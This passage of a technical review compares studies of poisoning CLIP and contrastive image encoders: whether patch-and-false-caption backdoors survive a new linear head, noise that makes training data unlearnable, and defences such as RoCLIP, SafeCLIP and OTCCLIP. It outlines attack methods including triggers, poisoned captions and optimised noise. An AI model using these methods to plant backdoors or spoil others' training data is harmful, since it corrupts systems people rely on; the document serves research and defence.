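Kuniyilh and Machacy write that backdoors in the feature space can persist across later tasks, which is true of only some models. The next table compares the tests that use a patch and false captions. It excludes attacks that adjust the patch to resemble the target.

| Test | How the attacker poisoned CLIP | New task | Zero-shot attack success | Attack success with new head |
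|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | From scratch, 150 to 1,500 pairs in 3 million | ImageNet | 50% with 300 pairs | Sometimes fails, no rate given |
| Bansal and colleagues | From scratch, 1,500 in 3 million | ImageNet | 99.94% | 89.81% |
| *BadCLIP++* | Fine-tuning, 1,500 in 500,000 | ImageNet | 97.00% | 0.19% |
| *BadCLIP++* | Fine-tuning, rate as above | CIFAR-10 | Not given | 23.39% |
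| Xiang and colleagues | Started from OpenAI's weights, rate not given | CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The poisoning rate alone is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor survives a new head. The fine-tuned model in the third row had the same number of poisoned pairs as the model in the second row but six times the poisoning rate (0.3% of its captioned set, compared with 0.05%). Its backdoor still almost disappeared with a new head.

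The number of poisoned pairs may explain the 2021 result that some backdoors worked zero-shot but not through a probe. Carlini and Terzis don't specify the poisoning rates at which this happened. If it happened with 150 or 300 pairs, their finding is compatible with a strong backdoor at 1,500 pairs.

Training settings probably matter too. With 300 poisoned pairs in the same captioned dataset, Carlini and Terzis reached 50% success in zero-shot use, while Bansal and colleagues reached 98.1%. Bansal's team trained for about 1.5 million steps (64 passes through the data in batches of 128 pairs), compared with about 88,000 for Carlini and Terzis (30 passes in batches of 1,024). Bansal's team also used different captions and put the patch in random places instead of a fixed corner. In the 2021 tests, random placement gave more similar features for triggered images once there were more than about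 300 poisoned pairs.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

A short round of fine-tuning changes an encoder much less than training from scratch does. Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's pretrained model by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They made five passes through the data with a starting learning rate of 0.000001, 1/500 of the rate they used to train from scratch. The backdoor still succeeded 94.6% of the time in zero-shot use, and zero-shot accuracy on clean images fell from 59.6% to 58.4%.

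They don't report a probe result for this model. But in *BadCLIP++* and the 2024 *BadCLIP* study, which also fine-tuned OpenAI's model, ordinary patch triggers almost never worked through a probe trained on ImageNet. A small change may make the banana caption the closest match for a triggered image without moving the image's features near those of real bananas. Training from scratch gives the encoder far more opportunity to organise its features around the trigger.

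Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Xiang and colleagues also started from OpenAI's weights and the new classifier inherited the backdoor completely. In describing their reproductions, they give no poisoning rates or training settings for the image backdoors, and they don't say whether the classifier on frozen features was linear. They included each attack in the audit only after it had worked in its original type of test. For these three attacks, that test was zero-shot classification on CIFAR-10, and the new classifier then sorted images into the same ten classes.

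### Overlap between the poisoned data and the new task

The audit probably used CIFAR-10 images in its poisoned training as well as its tests. In zero-shot use, encoders with the three image backdoors had clean accuracy between 97.06% and 97.64%. Radford and colleagues had reported about 91% zero-shot and 95% with a linear probe for OpenAI's original ViT-B/32. Exceeding both figures suggests that the reproductions involved fine-tuning the encoder on CIFAR-10's training images.

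The dog-and-cat example shows why this could matter. Suppose fine-tuning on clean cat photographs moves them from (0, 1, 0) to their caption's position at (0, 0.6, 0.8). A head trained on the new features would no longer ignore the third one. Its score for "cat" minus its score for "dog" would be proportional to

$$
-z_1+0.6z_2+0.8z_3
$$

For the triggered dog at (0.6, 0, 0.8), this is −0.6 + 0.64, or 0.04. The new head would now label it "cat", although neither the trigger nor the triggered image's features have changed. The backdoor survives because the real cats have moved to the region where the poison put the triggered dog.

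Jia and colleagues varied the unlabelled images they used to install a backdoor. The attack worked better with images from the encoder's own training set but did not require them. With those images, it succeeded 98.30% of the time on house numbers and 99.55% on STL-10. With photographs of food, it succeeded 84.80% and 98.15% of the time, respectively.

The new tasks also differ in size, with 1,000 classes in ImageNet but only ten in CIFAR-10. *BadCLIP++* reports 23.39% for an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, which is above chance but far below the audit's 100%. None of these studies varies the poisoned data, the training method and the new task one at a time, so the effect of each remains unknown.

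### When the trigger and the class become entangled

Backdoors may survive a new head more reliably when the encoder learns the trigger and the class content together. Li, Pang and colleagues studied this in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), using encoders trained without captions to match two altered copies of each picture. The attacker can't supply a false caption, so they poison 1% of the training set by adding a trigger to real images of the target class. Each pair of copies of a poisoned image contains both the class and the trigger, which encourages the encoder to associate them.

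In ordinary supervised classifiers, triggered images and clean images of the target class formed separate clusters, even though the classifier gave them the same label. In the encoders trained without labels, the two groups overlapped. Li and colleagues examined the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images. For one encoder trained on CIFAR-100, about 31% of these neighbours were triggered images, and roughly the same share were clean images of the target class.

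As the trigger got stronger, attack success rose to 100% and then dropped quickly. A very strong trigger hides the class content, so the encoder learns a weaker association between the two.

They also trained a new classifier on features from each of several depths in one encoder. At the earliest depth, clean accuracy was 64.5% and attack success was 15.2%. At the last, clean accuracy was 83.1% and attack success was 86.4%. Taking features from an earlier layer would weaken the backdoor, but the user would lose much of the accuracy that made the encoder useful.

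Poisoned captions work differently, because the trigger usually appears on unrelated pictures and only the false caption connects it to the target class. Bansal and colleagues found that triggered images formed their own cluster, well away from real images of bananas, the target class. They measured distance as two minus twice the cosine similarity. The average distance between an image and its triggered copy was 0.4 in a clean model (similarity 0.80) and 1.62 in a poisoned one (similarity 0.19). Clean banana images were 1.5 away from the triggered images (similarity 0.25).

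Even so, their probe labelled most triggered images "banana". Triggered images can form a separate cluster and still lie on the target class's side of every boundary the head draws. In the original dog-and-cat example, an image at (0, 0.25, 0.97) is far from the real cats, but the head compares 0.25 with 0 and labels it "cat". A backdoor that succeeds by such a small margin might depend on how the victim trains the head, which would help explain why repeated tests of one attack have given different success rates.

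### New tasks without the attacker's class

A new head may not include the attacker's target class, such as "banana". *BadCLIP++* includes a test on CIFAR-100, which has no banana class, and counts a label from a related group of classes as a success. With the ordinary patch, 0.72% of triggered images got such a label, compared with 47.67% for the 2024 *BadCLIP* attack and 86.63% for *BadCLIP++*. A patch that resembles the target class can therefore push images towards similar classes in a task the attacker never planned for.

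An attack success rate near zero also doesn't mean the trigger is harmless. With the ordinary patch backdoor, a probe that reads house numbers got about 41% of clean images wrong (59.15% clean accuracy) and 86.92% wrong when the patch was added. The backdoor may not have caused all of these extra errors, because a patch can cover part of a digit or distract from it, and the comparison doesn't include the same patch on an unpoisoned encoder.

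## Experiments that alter the whole training set to spoil the features

Poison can also leave an encoder with features of little use for any task. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, added faint noise to every image in an encoder's training set. A linear probe on the resulting features had a clean accuracy of 44.9%, compared with 91.8% without the noise, even though the probe's training images were clean. Noise does much less damage when the encoder is unpoisoned and only the labelled images contain it. In that case, Lu and colleagues found that a head lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy.

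All of these encoders learned from images alone. The main study of CLIP training measures search results instead of probe accuracy.

### Noise that makes the task too easy

A network can predict the label from the noise in unlearnable examples, so it can reach a low loss without learning what the pictures show. In these studies, the noise usually changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

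One common method, error minimisation, chooses the noise δ by solving

$$
\min_{\delta}\;\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname{Mean}\;\ell(x+\delta_x,\,y;\,\theta)
$$

where θ stands for all the weights of a network and δ_x is the noise added to image *x*. This is much easier than the nested problem of an attacker who adds a few images, because both steps lower the same loss. The designer can train the network a little, adjust the noise a little, and repeat.

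As an example of what data owners want to prevent, He and colleagues mention a company that collected billions of face photographs without consent to build a face recognition system. They also suggest that a hospital could add noise to pathology slides before sharing them. But the noise is an availability attack on anyone who trains on the data, and it harms them equally whether or not they have permission. The protection also may not last, because *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) describes a way to remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and an owner can't add better noise to copies that other people already have.

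### Poisoning an encoder that learns without labels

Noise designed for training with labels does little against contrastive learning, which brings the features of matching items together and pushes others apart. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found that error-minimising noise cut an ordinary supervised classifier's accuracy to 19.9%, but a clean probe on SimCLR's features still reached 91.3%. The noise marks the classes, which SimCLR doesn't use because it learns by matching two altered copies of each picture.

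He and colleagues therefore used the contrastive loss instead of the classification loss to choose the noise. Contrastive training also crops and recolours images heavily, so they optimised the noise to work after those changes. They tested two versions, one with separate noise for each image and one with the same noise for every image in a class. The table shows clean accuracy for a linear probe, with the stronger version in the last column.

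| Training method and dataset | No noise | Random noise | Contrastive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 90.4% | 44.9% |
| MoCo v2, CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 55.1% |
| BYOL, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 90.7% | 56.9% |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 58.5% | 19.9% |
| MoCo v2, CIFAR-100 | 65.2% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| BYOL, CIFAR-100 | 65.3% | 61.0% | 39.2% |
| SimCLR, ImageNet-100 | 69.3% | 67.5% | 48.2% |

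Random noise of the same size did little harm, so the damage comes from the pattern of the poisoning noise. MoCo and BYOL compare the encoder's output with that of a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder. He et al. think this makes these methods harder to poison because the noise has to work on both the encoder and its copy. The advantage is not reliable, since MoCo did almost as badly as SimCLR on CIFAR-100.

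These figures assume that the attacker knows the training method. When noise was made separately for each image using SimCLR, MoCo reached 82.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and BYOL reached 85.4%. Noise made using BYOL and shared by all images in a class transferred better, leaving all three methods with between 56.9% and 61.8% accuracy, but the attacker needs the labels to make it.

The features remained damaged even when the probe used a clean dataset instead. Accuracy on STL-10 fell from 78.2% to 43.1% with an encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and from 82.0% to 67.8% with one trained on poisoned ImageNet-100 images.

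### How the noise exploits the contrastive loss

A contrastive loss rewards an encoder for two things: giving copies of the same image similar features, called alignment, and spreading different images apart, called uniformity. For features of length one, the alignment loss is

$$
\operatorname{Mean}\,\|f(x')-f(x'')\|^2 = 2-2\,\operatorname{Mean}\,\langle f(x'),f(x'')\rangle
$$

where *x*′ and *x*″ are two altered copies of one image. Normally, the encoder has to recognise the content that survives cropping and recolouring. The poison offers an easier way to match the copies, because both contain the same noise. He and colleagues found that two copies of a poisoned image had almost identical features, while the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between two copies of a clean image could be as large as one. The training loss was low, but the encoder had learned far less about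 the pictures themselves.

Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, measured this effect for 16 kinds of noise. They subtracted the alignment loss on poisoned images from the loss on clean ones. The gap was 0.05 for error-minimising noise and 0.55 for contrastive poisoning. By the formula above, a gap of 0.55 means that the average cosine similarity between copies of the same image was 0.275 higher for poisoned images than for clean ones. Across the 16 kinds of noise, probe accuracy had a correlation of −0.82 with this gap and −0.88 with the corresponding gap in uniformity.

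### Noise that works with and without labels

A company that can't train a useful classifier on protected images with supervised learning might try contrastive learning instead, or vice versa. Wang, Zhu and Gao found that supervised training on CIFAR-10 still reached 94.5% accuracy when the images carried contrastive poisoning made for SimCLR. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) addresses this by adding a label-based term to the loss, but contrastive losses are slow to optimise.

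Wang, Zhu and Gao adapt error minimisation with labels by applying contrastive learning's strong cropping, recolouring and greyscale conversion while generating the noise. They observed that training a classifier on images altered this way also lowers the contrastive loss, so noise that makes the classifier's task too easy can do the same for contrastive learning. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took 2.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 48 hours for contrastive poisoning.

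| Dataset | Supervised accuracy, clean data | Supervised accuracy, with noise | SimCLR probe, clean data | SimCLR probe, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 18.9% | 91.3% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 63.9% | 13.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | 77.8% | 5.1% | 61.8% | 5.2% |

The fall to 5.2% on ImageNet-100 is not directly comparable with the 48.2% of He and colleagues, because Wang, Zhu and Gao trained both the encoder and the probe on poisoned images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a probe trained on clean images, their own attacks did less damage, while contrastive poisoning did about as much as before. The encoder trained on their poisoned images evidently kept some useful information about clean images, but the features of clean and poisoned images differed so much that a probe trained on one kind worked badly on the other.

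This difference probably also explains conflicting results for an older kind of noise, called adversarial poisoning. A SimCLR probe reached 81.5% accuracy in He and colleagues' test, but less than 50% in Wang, Zhu and Gao's. Wang, Zhu and Gao argue that an unauthorised collector would have only poisoned images, which is reasonable for a stolen dataset. But someone who downloads a poisoned encoder and labels their own photographs would train the probe on clean images, so He and colleagues' results are the better guide to the risk in that case.

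### What happens when some images stay clean

Contrastive poisoning weakens quickly when the attacker can't alter every image. He et al. varied the share of CIFAR-10 images that contained noise and trained SimCLR both on the mixture and on the clean images alone.

| Poisoning rate (encoder's training set) | Probe accuracy, all images | Probe accuracy, clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
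| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

When 90% of the images are poisoned, the victim would do better to discard them and train on the rest, if they could tell which ones were poisoned. The poison makes almost no difference at a rate of 20%. The noise from Wang, Zhu and Gao is also fragile. Leaving 5% of the images clean raised supervised accuracy from 18.9% to 75.6% and SimCLR's probe accuracy from 52.4% to 69.7%.

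An outsider is unlikely to spoil a web-scale encoder this way, because they would have to alter most of the hundreds of millions of images it trains on. The method suits an owner who controls a whole collection.

### Captioned images and CLIP

CLIP matches an image with its caption instead of with another copy of the image, so noise in the image has no counterpart in an unaltered caption. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, add a counterpart by putting a text trigger of three or five words at the start of each caption. They adjust the noise and the trigger in turn to lower CLIP's loss. Meanwhile, they shuffle the original captions but keep each image with its own trigger, so that the noise becomes linked to the trigger and not to the caption's meaning. A trigger shared by every caption in a batch wouldn't help, because CLIP couldn't use it to tell which caption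 belongs to which image.

The experiments used CLIP models trained from scratch on three captioned datasets. The table shows how often a search with a clean test image returned the right caption among the first ten results.

| Training data | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.7% | 46.5% | 65.1% |
| Error-minimising image noise only | 13.8% | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| Noise and three-word trigger | 4.1% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
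| Noise and five-word trigger | 3.8% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Random ranking | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The trigger helped most on the smallest dataset. Liu and colleagues suggest that captions in a small set are too scattered for image noise alone to form a consistent link with them. On MS-COCO, which has about 83,000 training images, noise without a trigger caused most of the damage.

These results don't determine what would happen to a linear probe. Suppose poisoning merely rotated every image vector *u* by the same rotation *R*. Searches would fail because the image vectors would no longer match the captions. But a head with weights *Rw* would give exactly the same scores as before, since

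$$
(Rw)^{\top}(Ru)=w^{\top}u
$$

The actual damage is probably worse than a rotation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model trained on clean data focused on the main object in the picture, but the poisoned model did not. An encoder trained from scratch to detect noise does not need to learn much about objects, so a probe would probably lose a lot of accuracy, though nobody seems to have measured how much. More recent work, such as *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), aims to protect data from being used to fine-tune large vision-language models.

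Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's released CLIP models on photographs of 200 public figures with altered names. They made the noise and triggers using CLIP's ResNet-50. With a three-word trigger, the share of successful searches fell from 80.7% to 6.7% on that model, but only from 94.0% to 93.3% on the ViT-B/32 vision transformer. Architecture can't fully explain the difference, because noise made with a ResNet-50 did work on the same kind of transformer when they trained it from scratch. The transformer's pre-trained weights probably helped protect it.

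### Why a sound frozen encoder resists

Lu and colleagues tested error-minimising noise on the labelled images used to train a head. They altered all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which left no clean images and so made the poisoning rate infinite on their scale. The encoders were the SimCLR ResNet-18 and MoCo v3 ResNet-50 from their other experiments. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole pre-trained network, and they used the original study of this noise for results on networks trained from scratch.

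| Network | What the victim trains | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, with noise | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Everything, from scratch | 94.77% | 19.93% | 74.84 |
| ResNet-18 | Everything, from SimCLR weights | 95.22% | 68.79% | 26.43 |
| ResNet-18 | Head only | 89.71% | 82.16% | 7.55 |
| ResNet-50 | Everything, from scratch | 94.42% | 18.89% | 75.53 |
| ResNet-50 | Everything, from MoCo weights | 95.09% | 66.05% | 29.04 |
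| ResNet-50 | Head only | 93.03% | 85.15% | 7.88 |

Starting from good weights prevented most of the damage, and freezing them prevented most of what remained. Altering every image harmed the head about as much as adding 3% carefully chosen images.

The noise can affect a head only by changing the encoder's features. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, froze the early layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and found that those layers' outputs for clean and altered images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. The noise consists largely of fine detail, whereas the early layers respond mainly to the broader structure of natural images. In a network trained from scratch, these layers can learn to amplify the noise. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, the pretrained network reached 64.93% accuracy with the first two of its four blocks frozen, compared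 with 18.47% for a network trained from scratch.

This filtering may explain less of Lu and colleagues' result, because they optimised their noise for the frozen encoder. The direction of the noise probably matters too. The encoder already separates dogs from buses, so the easiest way to lower the loss on a dog photograph is to make its features more typical of dogs. In the earlier one-weight example, this might raise every signed feature from 1 to 3. The trained weight would still be positive, so the head would still label every clean image correctly.

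Noise linked to wrong classes might do more harm. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Priors Backfire* to override what the pre-trained network recognises in the picture. With an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, this noise cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.10% to 14.40%, while error-minimising noise cut it to 61.82%. The whole network was trainable, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a head on a frozen encoder.

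The noise also works better when its designer knows the encoder's weights. Wang, Ni and colleagues reduced accuracy to about 28% with noise made using the victim's pre-trained weights, but accuracy was at least 45% when the weights differed. They consider such knowledge unrealistic, but it is easier to obtain when the victim uses a public encoder such as CLIP's.

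## Defence experiments: what protection costs in linear-probe accuracy

Freezing a clean encoder limits the damage from poisoned labels, but it doesn't help if the encoder was trained on poisoned captions. Developers can defend an encoder during training or repair it afterwards, and several methods bring attack success close to zero. Published results differ on how these defences affect linear-probe accuracy. Averaged over ten datasets, accuracy with a defence called RoCLIP rose by 5.9 percentage points in one paper and fell by 8.3 in another. Different training settings explain much of the gap. RoCLIP also randomly alters its training images, which raises probe accuracy by itself and hides part of the accuracy lost to the defence.

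### RoCLIP and its pool of captions

A poisoned pair does harm because the model trains on the same image with the same false caption in every pass through the data. RoCLIP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, interrupts this repetition by sometimes pairing an image with a different caption.

During training, RoCLIP keeps a pool of text features from recent captions, equal in number to 2% of the dataset. Each batch adds its captions' features to the pool and replaces the oldest ones. In two passes out of three, the model trains on the real pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss. In the third, it trains on each image paired with the pool caption whose features are closest to the image's, instead of the image's own caption. RoCLIP also applies random changes, known as augmentation, to its training data throughout. It crops, flips, recolours and blurs images, and it swaps or deletes words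 in captions or replaces them with synonyms.

RoCLIP relies on false pairs being slow to learn. Thousands of correct pairs about deer push the encoders in roughly the same direction, so photographs of deer soon move close to captions about deer. The rest of the data does not reinforce a pair that joins a deer photograph to a caption about a truck. In one run, Yang and colleagues added 15 such pairs and recorded which captions in the pool the encoders matched to the images. The encoders matched most clean images to a caption from the right category, and the poisoned images to captions about something other than trucks. Early in training, they often match even clean images to the wrong captions, so RoCLIP keeps the real captions most of the time.

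The main test trained a ResNet-50 image encoder on one million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The attacker targeted 16 images, using 50 false captions for each (0.005% of the training pairs). RoCLIP reduced the number of targets that received the attacker's label from 15 without a defence to two. It also cut the success rate of a backdoor attack with 150 poisoned pairs from 78% to zero. In a smaller run, RoCLIP lengthened training by about 6%.

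### SafeCLIP and its two sets of data

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, tried to exclude poisoned pairs from the CLIP loss entirely. They had found that one ordinary pass through the data made poisoned pairs look as well matched as clean ones, even at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. Their method, SafeCLIP, therefore sorts the pairs before normal training starts.

1. The two encoders train separately for five passes, one on images alone and the other on captions alone. Each learns to match an altered copy of an item with a close neighbour of that item. Deer photographs gather together and so do truck captions, but nothing connects the two groups.
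2. The model makes one pass through the real pairs with the CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This links large groups, such as deer photographs and deer captions, but hardly affects a few false pairs.
3. SafeCLIP measures the similarity of every image to its caption and uses the results to divide the pairs into a safe set and a risky set.
4. Normal training begins. Safe pairs, with augmentation, go through the CLIP loss. The images and captions of risky pairs continue to train separately.
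5. After each pass, SafeCLIP measures the similarities again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

The third step fits two bell curves to the similarities, one for well-matched pairs and one for the rest. For a pair with similarity *s*, the probability of belonging to the upper curve is

$$
p=\frac{\pi_1\,N(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{\pi_0\,N(s;\mu_0,\sigma_0)+\pi_1\,N(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}
$$

where *N* is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and π is the share of the data under that curve. A pair is safe if *p* is above 0.9. Suppose the curves have equal shares, means of 0.1 and 0.4, and standard deviations of 0.1. A pair with a similarity of 0.35 has a probability of 95% and is safe. At 0.30 the probability is 82%, so the pair is risky although it lies nearer the upper curve.

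Such a strict rule keeps many clean pairs out of the safe set. On one million pairs with a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the first safe set contained only 11.4% of the data. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would have admitted 45.2%, but the proportion of poison would have been about 17 times as high. With one slow pass in the second step, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs entered the safe set. With two passes, 6.8% entered, and with none, 12.28% did, because the encoders had not yet aligned images with their captions.

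On datasets of one million and three million pairs, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to zero. It also cut the success rates of four kinds of backdoor attack from between 58% and 100% to at most 0.3%. RoCLIP did as well on these two datasets, but on the smaller Visual Genome dataset, targeted attacks still succeeded 37.5% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP's opening steps could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones.

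### Opposite results for the same defence

The same three researchers wrote both papers, but the papers report opposite effects of RoCLIP on probe accuracy. The table shows clean linear-probe accuracy on five of the ten datasets and the average over all ten.

| Probe task | CLIP, 1 million pairs | RoCLIP, 1 million | CLIP, 3 million pairs | RoCLIP, 3 million | SafeCLIP, 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
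| CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 45.9% | 54.2% |
| Food photographs | 44.9% | 54.1% | 54.8% | 47.9% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet | 22.2% | 24.1% | 33.2% | 21.8% | 34.3% |
| Textures | 48.2% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 53.5% | 62.9% |
| Average of ten | 48.8% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 48.2% | 57.0% |

When trained on one million pairs, RoCLIP had linear-probe accuracy up to 12 points higher than plain CLIP. Accuracy on flower photographs fell from 99.5% to 99.2%, despite the 2023 paper's claim that RoCLIP improved the probe on all ten datasets. When trained on three million pairs, RoCLIP averaged 8.3 points lower than plain CLIP, and slightly lower than plain CLIP trained on only one million.

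In the larger test, Yang and colleagues replaced the captions in every second pass of RoCLIP training, which they considered necessary at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. They stopped RoCLIP after 24 passes because longer training makes attacks on it much more successful, but trained plain CLIP and SafeCLIP for 48. RoCLIP was therefore trained on each image with its own caption 12 times, compared with 48 times for plain CLIP.

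An appendix to the 2023 paper helps separate these causes by varying how often RoCLIP replaces captions while keeping the same million pairs.

| Training on 1 million pairs | CIFAR-10 probe | CIFAR-100 probe | CIFAR-10 zero-shot | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 70.5% | 45.8% | 34.9% | 93.75% |
| RoCLIP, every third pass | 78.9% | 57.8% | 30.1% | 12.5% |
| RoCLIP, every second pass | 69.7% | 46.6% | 21.3% | 0% |

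More frequent replacement lowered probe accuracy by 9.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.2 on CIFAR-100. This removed RoCLIP's advantage over plain CLIP but did not put it far behind. The rest of the 8.3-point average loss on three million pairs probably comes from RoCLIP's shorter training, and perhaps from the size of the dataset, since augmentation adds less when the images are already more varied. Neither paper tests these two explanations separately. Any loss from the shorter training can fairly be counted against the defence, because RoCLIP needs to train for less time to resist poisoning.

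Replacing captions in every second pass protected against much heavier poisoning. No targeted attack succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.5% per target, and only two of the 16 succeeded at 1%. The appendix lists identical accuracy figures for four poisoning rates from 0.005% to 1%, so they probably come from a single model. They don't show how heavier poisoning itself affects the probe.

### What augmentation adds and the pool takes away

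RoCLIP achieved its good result on one million pairs with both the pool and the augmentation. Yang and colleagues tested each one alone on 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, including 15 targeted pairs and 90 backdoored ones. All four models in the table trained for 30 passes.

| Training on 100,000 pairs | CIFAR-10 probe | CIFAR-100 probe | Targeted attack success | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
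| Plain CLIP | 62.1% | 37.4% | 75% | 42.3% |
| Augmentation only | 72.9% | 48.4% | 12.5% | 0.33% |
| Pool only | 60.1% | 36.5% | 0% | 0.67% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 67.1% | 39.6% | 0% | 0% |

The whole gain over plain CLIP comes from augmentation. The pool lowers probe accuracy with or without augmentation. On CIFAR-10 the drop is 2.0 points without augmentation and 5.8 points with it, and on CIFAR-100 it is 0.9 and 8.8 points.

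Whether RoCLIP lowers probe accuracy therefore depends on what the developer would have trained otherwise. It is safer than plain CLIP and gives a better probe, but compared with CLIP trained with augmentation, its probe accuracy is 5.8 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 points lower on CIFAR-100. Compared with augmentation alone, RoCLIP also reduces targeted attack success from 12.5% to zero and backdoor success from 0.33% to zero. The targeted test used only 16 images, so the difference there is two images, and this can't establish that the pool adds much protection at these poisoning rates. The pool may matter more against heavier poisoning, where augmentation alone has not been tested.

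Replacing an image's caption with another from the pool separates poisoned images from their false captions, but it can also make clean pairs less accurate. A photograph of a brown dog asleep on a sofa may receive a caption about a dog in a park. The new caption still contains "dog", but it omits the sofa and wrongly links the image to a park. Larger pools reduce this problem because they offer a better choice of captions. With augmentation, CIFAR-10 probe accuracy was 64.5% with a pool of 256 captions, 67.1% with 2,048 and 67.9% with 21,845. Both attacks failed at all three pool sizes, so larger pools improved accuracy without any visible loss of protection.

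The larger comparisons lack the most useful baseline, plain CLIP with the same augmentation. SafeCLIP, for example, augments its safe pairs, so its average gain of 0.5 points over plain CLIP might become a loss against an augmented model. On one million pairs, the 2024 paper reports CIFAR-10 probe accuracy of 71.9% for SafeCLIP and 70.5% for plain CLIP, but SafeCLIP trained for 48 passes, while all the plain CLIP figures in that comparison match those of the 2023 paper, where training stopped after 24.

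Longer training seems to help SafeCLIP recover accuracy, because more pairs join the safe set. After 64 passes over one million pairs, the safe set contained 80% of the data. Probe accuracy rose to 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.5% to 28.7% on ImageNet, and both attacks tested still failed every time.

### OTCCLIP and the matching of parts

RoCLIP compares a whole image with a whole caption, using one vector for each. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that a single vector leaves out details that could help identify a false pair or find a better replacement. Their method, OTCCLIP, also uses a pool but compares regions of the image with individual words in the caption.

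The comparison uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move goods from a set of suppliers to a set of customers. Here the image regions are the suppliers and the words are the customers. If region *u* and word *v* have similarity *s*, moving one unit of weight between them costs 1 − *s*. OTCCLIP looks for the plan *T* with the lowest total cost,

$$
\min_{T\ge 0}\;\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-s_{uv})
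$$

where each region must send out all its weight and each word must receive its full share. An extra term makes the problem quick to solve approximately, by rescaling the rows and columns of *T* in turn.

This example uses an image with two regions, a deer and some grass, and a pool of two captions reduced to their main words. The similarities below are invented, and every region and word has a weight of one half.

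| Image region | "Deer" | "Meadow" | "Truck" | "Grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For the caption "deer, meadow", the optimal plan sends the deer region to "deer" and the grass region to "meadow", with a transport cost of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. For "truck, grass", the grass region matches "grass" almost perfectly, but the deer region has to go to "truck", so the transport cost is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The method assigns the image the first caption because its transport cost is lower. Because every word must receive its share, one excellent match can't hide a bad one.

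OTCCLIP reassigns captions in this way every second pass. It also adds two terms to the training loss, one that brings matching regions and words closer together and another that preserves relationships within the image and within the caption. The next table compares the methods on one million pairs. The attack success rates come from Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

| Method | Average probe accuracy, ten datasets | Targeted attack success | Patch backdoor success | Time per pass |
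|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 48.8% | 93.75% | 93.25% | Not given |
| RoCLIP | 54.7% | 56.25% | 11.72% | 1 h 23 min |
| SafeCLIP | 51.3% | 6.25% | 0% | 4 h 11 min |
| OTCCLIP | 56.7% | 0% | 0% | 2 h 7 min |

OTCCLIP has the best accuracy and protection, but its accuracy is probably not directly comparable with the other models'. The figures for plain CLIP and RoCLIP match those in the 2023 paper on all ten datasets, so they probably come from models trained for 24 passes under a much lighter attack, whereas OTCCLIP trained for 32. The attack succeeded on two of 16 targets against the RoCLIP model that scored 54.7%, and there is no reason to think that model would show the 56.25% attack success rate in the next column.

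OTCCLIP's lead over RoCLIP also comes mostly from one dataset. On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, OTCCLIP's probe reached 84.95% and RoCLIP's 72.15%. This gap accounts for more than 60% of the difference in their average accuracy. Across the other nine datasets, OTCCLIP leads by less than one point on average.

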